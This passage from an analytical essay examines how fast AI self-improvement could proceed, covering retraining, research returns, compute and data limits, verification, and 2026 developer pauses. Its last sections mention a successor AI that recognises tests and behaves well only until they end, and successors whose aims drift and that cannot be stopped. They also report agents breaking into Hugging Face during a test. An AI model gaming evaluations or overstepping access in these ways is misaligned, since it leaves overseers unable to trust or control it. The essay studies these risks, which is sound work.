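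| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run of 30 days | First run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

In the middle case, retraining lengthens five months to 16 if the first run took 100 days, and to ten if it took 30. The length of the first run matters because new training has to add noticeably to what the AI has already learned. After 60 days in the 100-day case, each unit of computing power does four times as much useful training as at the start, but the AI's total training, measured in units of the original algorithm, has grown by only about 60%. A shorter first run leaves a smaller total to add to, so better algorithms have an effect sooner.

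The two answers differ mainly in what they assume about the years before the threshold. The theoretical argument assumes that automation is gradual and that developers shorten their training runs as research speeds up, so the runs are already short by the time software improves ten times as fast. The spreadsheet assumes that developers reach that speed while their runs still take 100 days. Retraining would therefore limit the rate more tightly if the threshold arrived suddenly. That is some comfort, because people would also have the least time to prepare in that case.

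Splitting computing power between training and research probably contributes too. Giving half of it to training halves the initial speed of research. If everything ran at half speed, five months would become ten, which is the result for the 30-day run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, report that the run that produces a finished model uses less than half of a developer's research computing power, and that experiments and unreleased models use much of the rest. If that remained true after the threshold, an equal split would overstate how much retraining slows research.

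Davidson's models also leave out improvements that need no retraining, such as better tools or more efficient ways to run a model. Forethought's note says that large gains of this kind could allow a very fast takeoff. The spreadsheet could also overstate the speed of takeoff, because it lets each new round of training build on the last, which is easier than starting again with random weights. Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, made a version in which developers have to start from scratch.

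Both of Davidson's models also allow training runs to become shorter without limit, which is why they can still produce singular growth. Ord's theorem calls this assumption into question. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, each of which depends on the previous one, and adding chips shortens each step only up to a point. If runs could never take less than a week, growth in Davidson's models would no longer be singular, though it could still be very fast.

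### How long training runs take

Davidson assumed that a leading training run typically took three months in early 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates from 38 models that the length of such runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020. If the trend continued from Davidson's starting point, runs would take a little over five months by December 2026.

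A developer can also shorten a run by using more chips. Suppose a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Then 30,000 chips would finish in just over three months, and 100,000 chips in 29 days. The trend is toward longer runs, but larger stocks of chips allow shorter ones, so three months is still a reasonable rough estimate for late 2026. A developer with enough chips, however, could come close to Davidson's 30-day case.

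So far, then, the trend has been towards longer runs, the opposite of what Davidson's theoretical argument assumes. But it probably can't continue for long. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months are wasteful, and that the trend would reach this limit around 2027. A developer that wants the best model by a certain date can start early and train for longer, or wait and start with better algorithms and chips. If efficiency grows at a continuous rate *g*, a run of length *d* that ends on that date achieves an amount of useful training proportional to

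*d* × *e*^(−*gd*).

This is greatest when *d* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI estimates that each year algorithms become three times as efficient and chips provide 1.35 times as much computing power for the same money. Together these give *g* = 1.4 per year, so the best length is 8.6 months.

The same formula suggests that if software efficiency doubled every month after the threshold, as it does at the start of Davidson's spreadsheet, the best length for a training run would fall to about six weeks. A longer run would finish with algorithms so out of date that a developer who started later would overtake it. Developers who saw the speed-up coming would therefore have a strong reason to shorten their runs, as the theoretical argument assumes. The slowdown from retraining would then probably be closer to Davidson's 30-day case than to his 100-day case.

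A full cycle is longer than its training run. Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and a model's announcement. Only part of this delay lengthens the cycle, because a developer can use a model for research before announcing it. Anthropic has also added a 14-day delay before a new model may help improve future ones, according to Gangwar's *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (2026).

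A six-week run followed by a two-week wait would make an eight-week cycle. In three months, an AI could complete only one cycle and start a second. A three-month takeoff would therefore need either an enormous gain from a single retraining or progress that came mostly from changes that don't require retraining.

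## Experiments, computing power and data as limits

Even if training took no time, an AI would still have to find improvements worth making. It could copy itself onto every chip its developer owned, but running more copies would require more chips. It also could not use the results of experiments that nobody had run, or learn from data that nobody had collected. Step 4 of the argument holds only if no shortage of chips, experimental results or data is severe enough to stretch growth from months into years.

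### Harder ideas and more researchers

The equation for research in the previous section comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995. Written as a percentage growth rate, it is

growth rate of *A* = *δL*^*λ* / *A*^*β*,

where *A* is again the efficiency of the software, *L* is the number of researchers, *λ* reflects how much they duplicate one another's work, and *β* reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI gives two examples of easy gains that AI developers have already made. They removed duplicated text from training data, and they corrected the balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it learns from. Nobody can make the same discovery twice.

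The growth rate stays constant only if *L*^*λ* rises as fast as *A*^*β*. Each doubling of research effort then produces *λ*/*β* doublings of software efficiency. This ratio is the *returns to software research*, or *r*. With the values used earlier (*λ* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.3), *r* is about 1.7.

Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, which is the earlier condition that *λ* must be greater than *β*. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, after which the same chips can run two researchers. What happens next depends on how many papers the later doublings need:

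| Papers needed for each doubling | Months for each doubling | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18, … | 2, 3, 4.5, … | 0.63 |
| 2, 4, 8, … | 2, 2, 2, … | 1 |
| 2, 3, 4.5, … | 2, 1.5, 1.1, … | 1.71 |

Ideas get harder to find in all three rows, but in the last row the difficulty rises slowly enough that modeled efficiency reaches infinity after eight months.

Takeoff can still be fast if *r* is below 1. If the first doubling after the threshold takes a month and *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software still becomes 32 times as efficient in about ten months. With an *r* of 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings would take less than three months in total.

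### Estimates of *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* from historical data by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Epoch AI estimates *r* at 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. Eth and Davidson started from figures like these and added gains that the figures leave out, such as better scaffolds, to reach a best guess of 1 to 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because developers' supply of chips was growing when the historical gains were made.

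Davidson and Thomas Houlden set out the adjustments one by one in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025):

| Adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, scaffolds and prompts bring further gains | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
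| Researchers no longer get larger machines that suit new algorithms | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before AI reaches the threshold | 1.2 |

They put a range of 0.4 to 3.6 around the final figure. They combine this figure with estimates of the initial speed-up and of how far software is from its ceiling, and conclude that AI would probably (about 60%) make more than three years of progress in under a year, with about a 20% chance of more than ten.

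These odds depend heavily on Davidson and Houlden's judgement. They treat every percentage change in *r* within their range as equally likely, and 58% of the range, measured that way, lies above 1, so their estimate of about a 60% chance that progress accelerates follows almost directly from where they placed the range. The most important adjustment is in the second row of the table, where they doubled *r* after considering small machine-learning experiments, which suggested a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. Without that doubling, the final figure would be 0.6, and progress would slow down.

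The distance to the ceiling is even less certain. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software at the threshold could become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient. Part of this gain comes from a better learning algorithm than the brain's, which they estimate at "maybe" 3 to 30 times, without explaining why it couldn't be 300. They say that guesswork significantly influences the results and that nobody should put much faith in the specific numbers. The calculation is more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for its percentages.

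### Whether thinking can replace experiments

AI researchers rarely know whether an idea works until they test it, and testing it takes chips. If a developer suddenly had a million AI researchers but no more chips, most of the researchers might have to wait their turn to run an experiment.

How much this would slow them down depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power. In the earlier example of code and human effort, a low elasticity meant that unlimited code could raise output by only 26%. The table uses the same formula, with equal weights and a starting output of 1, to show how much research a developer gets done when it adds researchers but no chips.

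| Elasticity | With 100 times the researchers | With a million times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power is 0, each researcher needs a fixed amount of computing power, so adding researchers without adding chips doesn't increase output. If it is below 1, adding researchers while computing power stays fixed can raise output only up to a limit. If it is above 1, careful thought can make up for almost any shortage of experiments.

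Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of exactly 1. In their scenario, AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able copies that think 30 times as fast, doing 900 times as much thinking in total. By their formula, this makes software progress 15 times faster. After considering other methods, they settle on a range of 2 to 32 times faster. If the elasticity were 0.5, the same workforce could at most double the pace.

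Eth and Davidson offer several reasons why a shortage of chips might matter less than it seems. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. AI researchers could catch bugs before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear. They could learn from small models and extrapolate to large ones, or work on prompts and scaffolds, which need little computing power to test. Some human researchers interviewed for the scenario *AI 2027* thought they would progress only 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. That suggests a fairly mild limit, but a tenfold cut would create a much smaller imbalance than 900 times as much thinking.

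### One set of records, two answers

The elasticity also describes how a company responds to prices. If it is 2, and salaries rise 1% relative to the price of computing power, the company will use about 2% more computing power per employee. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used this relationship to estimate the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

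Their first estimate of the elasticity was 2.58, which would mean that researchers can easily make up for a shortage of chips. When they instead measured computing power by how many experiments it could run at close to the scale of a leading model, the estimate was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

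The same records can give both answers, as an invented example shows. Suppose computing power becomes ten times cheaper relative to salaries, and a company responds by using 100 times as much per researcher. The elasticity measured in computing power is 2. But suppose the leading models also now need 100 times as much computing power to train. Each researcher can then run only as many leading-scale experiments as before, and each experiment costs ten times as much relative to a salary. The company has kept the same mix of researchers and experiments despite this price change, so the elasticity measured in experiments is 0.

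Whether software alone can drive an explosion depends on the choice between the two. If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion requires the usual condition that *r* be above 1. If it is below 1, growth becomes explosive only if *β* is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since human researchers could then set off an explosion without help from AI.

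The data are too weak to settle the matter, with only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. This implies that the number of leading-scale experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also fragile. When they calculated computing prices differently, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the dividing line.

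If researchers have to test ideas at close to full scale, better algorithms don't relieve the shortage of computing power, because developers also use them to build a stronger leading model, and the experiments have to keep up with it. But Davidson and Houlden point out that growth in computing power never gave developers more leading-scale experiments either, since the leading models grew as well. Software improved anyway, which is a good reason to doubt that progress would stop if the supply of chips did. It does not show that hundreds of times as many researchers could all find useful work.

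### The slower of two margins

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes the computing power that developers use to test ideas, train models and run AI researchers, and explains how a shortage for any of these uses could weaken the feedback loop.

Tadepalli concentrates on running the AI researchers. He objects that the usual equation treats more researchers as a replacement for better ones. Taken literally, it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore splits AI progress into two margins: *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency*, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

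Research output depends on both the share of tasks AI can do and the computing power available to run it, and neither can make up for the other. In the long run, whichever grows more slowly determines how fast output grows. If AI could do half of all research tasks, even unlimited computing power could raise output only about sixfold, because people would still have to do the other half. This figure comes from Tadepalli's formula, with his central estimate of how well one task can replace another. If AI could do 90% of tasks, the limit would be about 370-fold. But if the available chips could run only enough AI to match nine times the human staff, output could never exceed ten times its original level, whatever share of tasks AI could do.

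Each margin has its own version of *r*, and both must be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating. Efficiency has been rising about 2.5-fold a year while the research staff of leading developers has grown about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07. Tadepalli measures capability by the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes with a 50% success rate. According to the evaluation group METR, this length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work. After he removes the part of the doubling trend that came from larger training runs, the return on capability is 3.45.

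Efficiency is therefore the likelier obstacle, and it is very close to the dividing line. When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, both returns were above 1 in 49% of cases. He does not present this as the probability of an explosion. His model leaves out computing power for experiments, which he calls one of the biggest potential obstacles, and the possibility that AI becomes much better than people at choosing what to research. It also assumes that people always keep some share of the work, so it describes the approach to the threshold better than what follows.

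Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty in his result, more than learning all the other inputs together. Estimates of that rate differ by more than a factor of ten. One estimate is that better software makes it 3.2 times cheaper each year to run a model that reaches a fixed score on a science test. Another is that improvements to language models from 2012 to 2023 together made training about 6,900 times more efficient. Almost all of that gain came from changes whose benefits grow with scale. The other changes contributed a factor of only 2.6 over the whole period.

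With a fixed stock of chips, researchers could not move to larger scales. In a later article, Davidson suggests that progress in algorithms might be half as fast if the computing power for training stopped growing. This would halve *r*, and he says it "could very plausibly block" a software intelligence explosion. The return in Tadepalli's efficiency estimate would fall from 1.07 to about 0.5. Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 already includes a similar reduction, so halving it might count the same problem twice.

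Recent experience at Anthropic suggests that scale matters less than these figures imply. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that recent gains in what models can do came more from better algorithms than from computing power. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were the most capable in the world when they appeared. But Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His figures cover the training of finished models, not the experiments that led to the better algorithms, so they do not show how fast progress would be if the total stock of chips stayed the same.

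### Insights that depend on one another

More AI researchers may not help if each discovery depends on the one before. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, compares research to a computer program that can run only partly in parallel. By Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, if a share *p* of the work can be divided among *N* workers, the job gets done

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*)

times as fast. If 90% of scientific work is routine and can be divided, 100 workers finish it about nine times as fast, and no number of workers can do it more than ten times as fast. Liang thinks that this is why a "country of geniuses in a data center", in the phrase of Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, might compress a century of biology into ten years but not into ten months.

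Liang expects that almost none of the work of inventing new AI designs can be divided among workers. He allows that an AI could think faster than a person, and that at 100 times the speed it could do a year of this work in a few days. His argument is therefore about the number of AI researchers and does not rule out a fast takeoff.

He assumes, without proving it, that insight cannot be divided. Many researchers can look for the same insight at once, and only one has to find it. Suppose a new design needs ten insights in a fixed order, and a day's attempt at any one of them has a 1% chance of success. A single researcher would need about 1,000 days. A hundred researchers working independently and sharing each success would need about 16 days, but even a million would need ten. Beyond that, only faster attempts would help. Faster thinking would shorten the attempts if they consisted only of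 thought, but not if each included an experiment that takes a day to run.

Davidson and Houlden's model has the same feature in a milder form. Having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times faster in the model, while having each researcher think 30 times faster makes it 5.5 times faster.

### Choosing better experiments

An AI that chose its experiments well would need fewer of them, which would have much the same effect as having more chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this ability on eight open-ended research problems, such as selecting training data for a language model. The AI being tested chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate coding agent did the programming in every case. Each attempt could use a single chip for up to 40 hours. The team recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, at least two per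 problem, and compared the AI with the best human attempt at each problem.

The best AI, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as these experts, so it typically reached the same score in less than half the computing time. The estimate rests on only eight problems, so the plausible range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

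If the recent trend continued for a year, AI would choose experiments 16 times as efficiently, which would offset a large shortage of chips. This is some of the best evidence that research can speed up without more chips. But the quality of the final results doubled about every 15 months throughout, with no acceleration. The efficiency measure is based on how quickly an AI matches the experts' score, with no extra credit for going far beyond it. AI may therefore be getting much faster at matching good researchers without improving as quickly at surpassing them.

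Jaffe and Sherburn also had another model check 540 of the AI systems' final solutions for new ideas. It found none with a major component that did not already exist in the literature. It also found none among about 1,600 other experiments from the most efficient attempts. The human experts' solutions contained no such inventions either, so the result may reflect the use of 40-hour problems more than the limits of AI. The tasks were also unusually easy to score. Two models were roughly half as efficient on versions of four tasks that hid the scoring method, though the sample was too small to rule out chance.

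Predicting results would save even more computing power, because an AI could skip experiments whose results it already knew. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best predictions closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the previous score and the best accuracy that random variation allows. On the current trend, models would close 90% of the gap by October 2030. The experiments that an AI still had to run would take as long as they do now, and results that nobody can predict are often the most informative.

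### Running out of data

Language models learned most of what they know from text that people wrote, and the supply of that text is growing much more slowly than the models' abilities. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson examines whether this could stop an intelligence explosion.

He is more concerned about the quality of data than the amount, which he does not expect to be the main problem. Better software can get the same ability from less data, and researchers can reuse one set of data for many experiments. To get high-quality data, developers now pay experts to demonstrate difficult tasks, and they build exercises in which an AI has to reproduce software that people wrote. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to create its own examples, which takes more thinking and computing power. It can do this because setting a hard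 problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it.

New ideas cause a further problem, which Davidson calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models understand the transformer, the design behind most language models, partly because their training data includes millions of explanations and discussions of it and programs that use it. If an AI invented a replacement, no such material would exist. Models still need far more examples than people do to learn something new, so one paper describing the invention would not be enough. An AI that had matched human researchers on familiar methods could fall behind them on its own inventions, at least until it had written a large body of examples or become able to learn from fewer.

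Davidson argues that these problems would lengthen every step by a similar proportion, so progress could still accelerate. Suppose successive improvements would otherwise take 8, 6 and 4.5 months, each three-quarters as long as the last. If a data shortage made every step 50% longer, they would take 12, 9 and 6.75 months. Each would still be three-quarters as long as the one before, but the whole series would take 48 months instead of 32. Davidson would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the length of an explosion.

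The conclusion depends on the delay staying proportionate. The delay could grow from one step to the next if each new method were further from anything people had written about. In this example, the delay would cancel the acceleration if it made each step a third longer relative to the one before. Davidson expects the delay to shrink instead, because AI would learn to manage with less data as it improved. Humans learn from far fewer examples than language models do, which shows that this is possible, but nobody knows how soon AI could match them.

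An AI could become an excellent AI researcher inside a data centre and still lack other skills, such as running a factory. Davidson replies that a good learning method usually works in many fields, even if a model trained with it in one field can't perform tasks in another. AlphaZero's method, for example, worked for both chess and Go. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, an AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from. Davidson guesses that AI could learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the intelligence explosion. On that timeline, AI would far exceed human ability in AI research well before it did so in other work.

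### Forecasts in late 2026

Forecasters disagree about how much these limits matter, but several have recently moved towards predicting a fast takeoff. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), from the group behind *AI 2027*, predicts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. It puts the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. If both happened on that schedule, they would be less than a year apart. The main evidence for the forecast is an estimate of how much AI already speeds up research at one company. That estimate includes the effects of any chip shortage so far, but AI has not yet multiplied the amount of thinking by anything close to 900, and the shortage could get worse.

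Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an earlier version of that group's model. This raised the chance that better choice of experiments alone would produce singular growth from 51% to 88%, and moved the median date for superhuman AI from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, which assumes that efficiency improves at the same rate on small problems with one chip as in the much larger experiments of leading developers.

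Ege Erdil expects these limits to matter more. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Davidson and Houlden cite an earlier article in which Erdil and a co-author doubted that a software explosion could continue beyond a tenfold gain in the efficiency of algorithms. Davidson and Houlden's own model predicts gains of at least several factors of ten. They estimate that a tenfold gain is equivalent to about a year of AI progress at recent rates. If software stopped improving at that point, further growth would require more chips, and the takeoff would probably take years.

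## Checking each change, and limits set on purpose

A self-improving AI needs to check whether each change to itself makes it more capable and whether it still has the same aims. Species can survive without such checks because selection removes harmful changes along with the organisms that carry them. An AI that made unchecked changes and kept no backup could destroy itself with its first serious mistake. Checking is therefore the closest software equivalent of a conservative constraint. Most changes to a working system damage it, so a careful developer keeps the old version until there is good evidence for the new one, and gathering that evidence takes time.

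### Proof before change

Schmidhuber's design for a Gödel machine, which inspired the Darwin Gödel Machine, sets the strictest standard of evidence for a change. The designers give the machine a program for its task, a formula that measures success, and axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and what they know about its surroundings. A second program runs alongside the main one and searches for a proof that switching to some new program now would bring more success, on average, than continuing to search. When it finds such a proof, the machine switches.

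The new program can differ from the old one in any respect, including how it searches for proofs. Because the machine compares switching now with waiting for any better change it might find, a switch is the best available choice, as far as the machine can prove from its axioms.

Yampolskiy classes this as a brute-force method, optimal in theory but too slow to use. If a proof takes 50 steps, with ten possible moves at each step, there are 10⁵⁰ possible sequences. A computer checking a trillion of them every second would need about 3 × 10³⁰ years to check them all.

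AI systems have proved long-standing conjectures without trying every possibility, so the search for a proof might become practical. Specifying what the machine should prove is harder. For something like the kernel that AlphaEvolve sped up, a proof could establish that the new routine gives the same outputs as the old one in fewer steps. But nobody has axioms that describe research well enough to prove that a new model will do it better.

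Proving that a successor keeps the same aims is also difficult. By Löb's theorem, a consistent mathematical system above a certain strength can't prove that everything it proves is true. A machine that relies only on proofs therefore can't establish that a successor using the same system will act only on true conclusions. It could accept a successor that used a weaker system, but each generation would then need a weaker system than the last. *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) lists the theorem among the obstacles to self-improvement. The theorem rules out only certainty, however, and mathematicians already teach students methods that they can't prove sound.

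### How much testing is enough

A developer that will settle for good odds can test a change instead. This is quick if the change makes a large difference. Suppose an agent succeeds at about 80% of its tasks. To tell a real gain from luck with reasonable confidence, each version needs to attempt roughly

8*s*(1 − *s*) / gain²

randomly chosen tasks, where *s* is the success rate. A gain of ten percentage points takes about 130 tasks and a gain of one point takes about 12,800. The Darwin Gödel Machine's tests cost roughly $6 per task, and at that price, 12,800 tasks would cost about $75,000. Giving both versions the same tasks reduces these numbers, but halving the gain still roughly quadruples the testing. So as the easy improvements run out, the remaining ones become harder to recognise as well as harder to find.

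Rare faults also take many tests to find. If a new version does something harmful in one task out of 10,000, then 1,000 tests have a 10% chance of revealing it. Raising the chance to 95% takes about 30,000 tests. A thousand copies working in parallel could finish 30,000 one-minute tasks in half an hour. If each task were a month-long research project, they would need two and a half years.

More tests don't solve every problem. Yampolskiy points out that changes involve trade-offs, so if one version plays better chess and another plays better poker, which one is the improvement depends on how much each game matters. He adds that nobody knows how to test for intelligence above the tester's own level. This is less of a problem where results are easy to check, as in chess, where a program can play its successor to see which is stronger. Aims are harder to test, because a successor clever enough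 to recognise a test could behave well until it was over.

### Errors that build up

Suppose each cycle has a 1% chance of introducing a harmful change that no test detects. After 100 cycles, a line of successors has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, chance of being free of such changes, so about 63% of lines would carry at least one. Yampolskiy compares this to the build-up of mutations in organisms. Bugs that do no immediate harm are hard to detect, and he worries that they could accumulate until the system breaks down or begins to misjudge its successors.

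This danger comes sooner when cycles are shorter. An agent that changes its scaffold every day completes 100 cycles in a little over three months, while a developer that retrains its model every three months would take 25 years to complete as many.

The 63% figure assumes that a fault missed by the first check is never found. If later checks had a 10% chance per cycle of finding and removing each hidden fault, new faults and repairs would balance at an average of 0.1 faults per line. About one line in ten would then carry a fault, whether after 100 cycles or 10,000. Developers can also go back to a clean saved version.

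This balance fails if a fault damages the checking itself. A version that is worse at noticing faults lets more through, including some that damage its judgement further. Liu and colleagues describe related risks for self-improving AI agents. Noisy or biased feedback can lead an agent to change the wrong component, and changes from different rounds can interfere.

Extra AI reviewers help only if they catch faults the others miss. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of faults, and every model in the same family misses half of those. Then adding reviewers from that family can't reduce the share of missed faults below 5%. Models from another developer, or people, might catch some of these, but human reviewers would make each cycle longer.

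### Losses and limits

A self-improvement loop can also lose part of its gains even when it has no dangerous fault. In the essay *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects AI to become central to its own development, but he expects friction to prevent the runaway growth that others predict.

An invented example shows what such losses could do. If every cycle brings a 10% gain, ability grows 117-fold in 50 cycles. If each cycle also loses 4% to undetected faults and changes that interfere with one another, ability grows only 15-fold. That growth is still exponential, and it could be fast if the cycles were short. But if the gain per cycle fell to 4% and the losses stayed the same, progress would stop. So it matters whether AI reduces the losses as fast as the gains shrink, and the evidence doesn't settle this. In the podcast *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and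 Jaggedness* (Lambert, 2026), Lambert and Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI both say they are very uncertain about where AI is heading.

Yampolskiy's 2015 paper collects several arguments that self-improvement must run into limits, mostly limits on how far it can go. One comes from Matt Mahoney's proof about programs that rewrite themselves without outside information. Anyone could reconstruct the *n*th version from the first version and the number *n*, so the *n*th version can contain only about log₂ *n* more bits of information than the first, or about 20 more bits after a million rewrites.

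The proof resembles the calculations of how much information selection can add to a genome, and like them it is a weak guide to ability. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess with little information beyond the rules, by using a great deal of computing power to work out their consequences. An AI that runs experiments also keeps taking in new information, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

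Yampolskiy also offers a proof by contradiction. If an AI can build a successor that solves a problem, then the AI could in effect already solve that problem, so it has not created any new ability. This is true only if we ignore time, but the speed of takeoff depends on how long problems take to solve. For example, someone who needs an hour to multiply two long numbers can build a calculator that does it instantly.

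He also argues that a system may be too complex to understand itself, as a squirrel can't understand its own brain. Understanding might also become harder as the system improves. Developers already improve neural networks that they don't understand, so a lack of understanding needn't stop progress, but it does make them rely more on tests.

### Whether an AI would hold back

The law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that an AI able to build a more capable one would have good reasons not to. The successor could have different aims and be impossible to stop, which is the same danger people fear from an AI much more capable than they are. Unless the AI knew how to give its successor the right aims, it might prefer to stay as it was.

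Competition could override this caution. Suppose an AI estimates a 20% chance that a successor would abandon its aims, but a 30% chance that a rival will overtake it and defeat those aims if it waits. If the successor would remove the rival's threat, building it is the safer choice.

Salib's argument applies only to an AI that cares what happens to its aims after its present task. A model that cares only about finishing its task might help train its successor as readily as it fixes a bug. The agents in the experiments described earlier rewrote their own scaffolds because researchers had set them up to do it, so those experiments don't show what an AI would choose for itself.

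An AI that is cautious about changing its aims could still make many improvements safely. A faster kernel that gives the same outputs doesn't change a model's aims, but retraining sets all the weights again and so could change those aims. This caution would therefore mostly affect retraining, which has produced the largest gains.

### Limits that people choose

AI developers face a similar choice, since each must weigh the danger of a more capable system against the danger that a rival builds one first. They could decide to slow down, or a government could make them.

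Yudkowsky sets such decisions aside when he asks how fast an AI could improve if nobody held it back. It makes sense to ask this first, because whether limits are needed, and how strict they must be, depends on the speed without them. A forecast that assumed restraint would also leave people unprepared if the restraint failed. But a forecast of what will happen has to include what people decide to do.

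*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests several rules that governments could adopt, including a limit on how much AI may improve each month. A limit of 10% a month would allow ability to grow about threefold in a year, however short the cycles became. The difficulty is agreeing on a measure of improvement that developers can't easily evade.

Enforced pauses are simpler to define, because a regulator only has to measure time. A minimum cycle time also rules out singular growth, by Ord's theorem. However, a pause limits the number of cycles, not the gain from each, so developers could respond by making larger changes. Ord prefers a moratorium, which continues until society decides there is a strong case for lifting it, instead of ending automatically as a pause does.

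Ord also suggests that developers report their cycle times. This would not slow anything down by itself, but it could help a government see that the loop was speeding up before the effects appeared in finished models.

### Pauses and reviews in 2026

Two leading developers voluntarily slowed part of their work in 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how well its aims match what its developers intend) and the security of its weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

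As an experiment, Anthropic also adopted the 14-day wait mentioned earlier. For each model that advances the frontier, the wait applies only to research on making future models more capable.

OpenAI's pauses followed specific problems. During a cybersecurity test in July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI also found that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that it classes as critical under its own rules. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results.) After a research model gained limited internet access,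 OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out safeguards for three stages. During research, models train in isolation from the live internet, and a central system can stop their output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. When staff begin to use a model, the company tests its alignment and monitors its behaviour. When the public gains access, the company adds safeguards against misuse. A model must pass a review before moving to the next stage.

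OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also proposes reviews during training. It says developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind airlines and nuclear plants use. OpenAI describes this rigour as a goal, because each new level of ability can bring unexpected behaviour.

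Reviews limit the rate of improvement only when work has to wait for them. A review that finishes while a training run continues doesn't lengthen the improvement cycle, but if the run has to stop until reviewers are satisfied, the wait adds to the cycle.

### Why six weeks might cost only days

The AI Futures Project's median estimate was that Anthropic's training delay would slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities by two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

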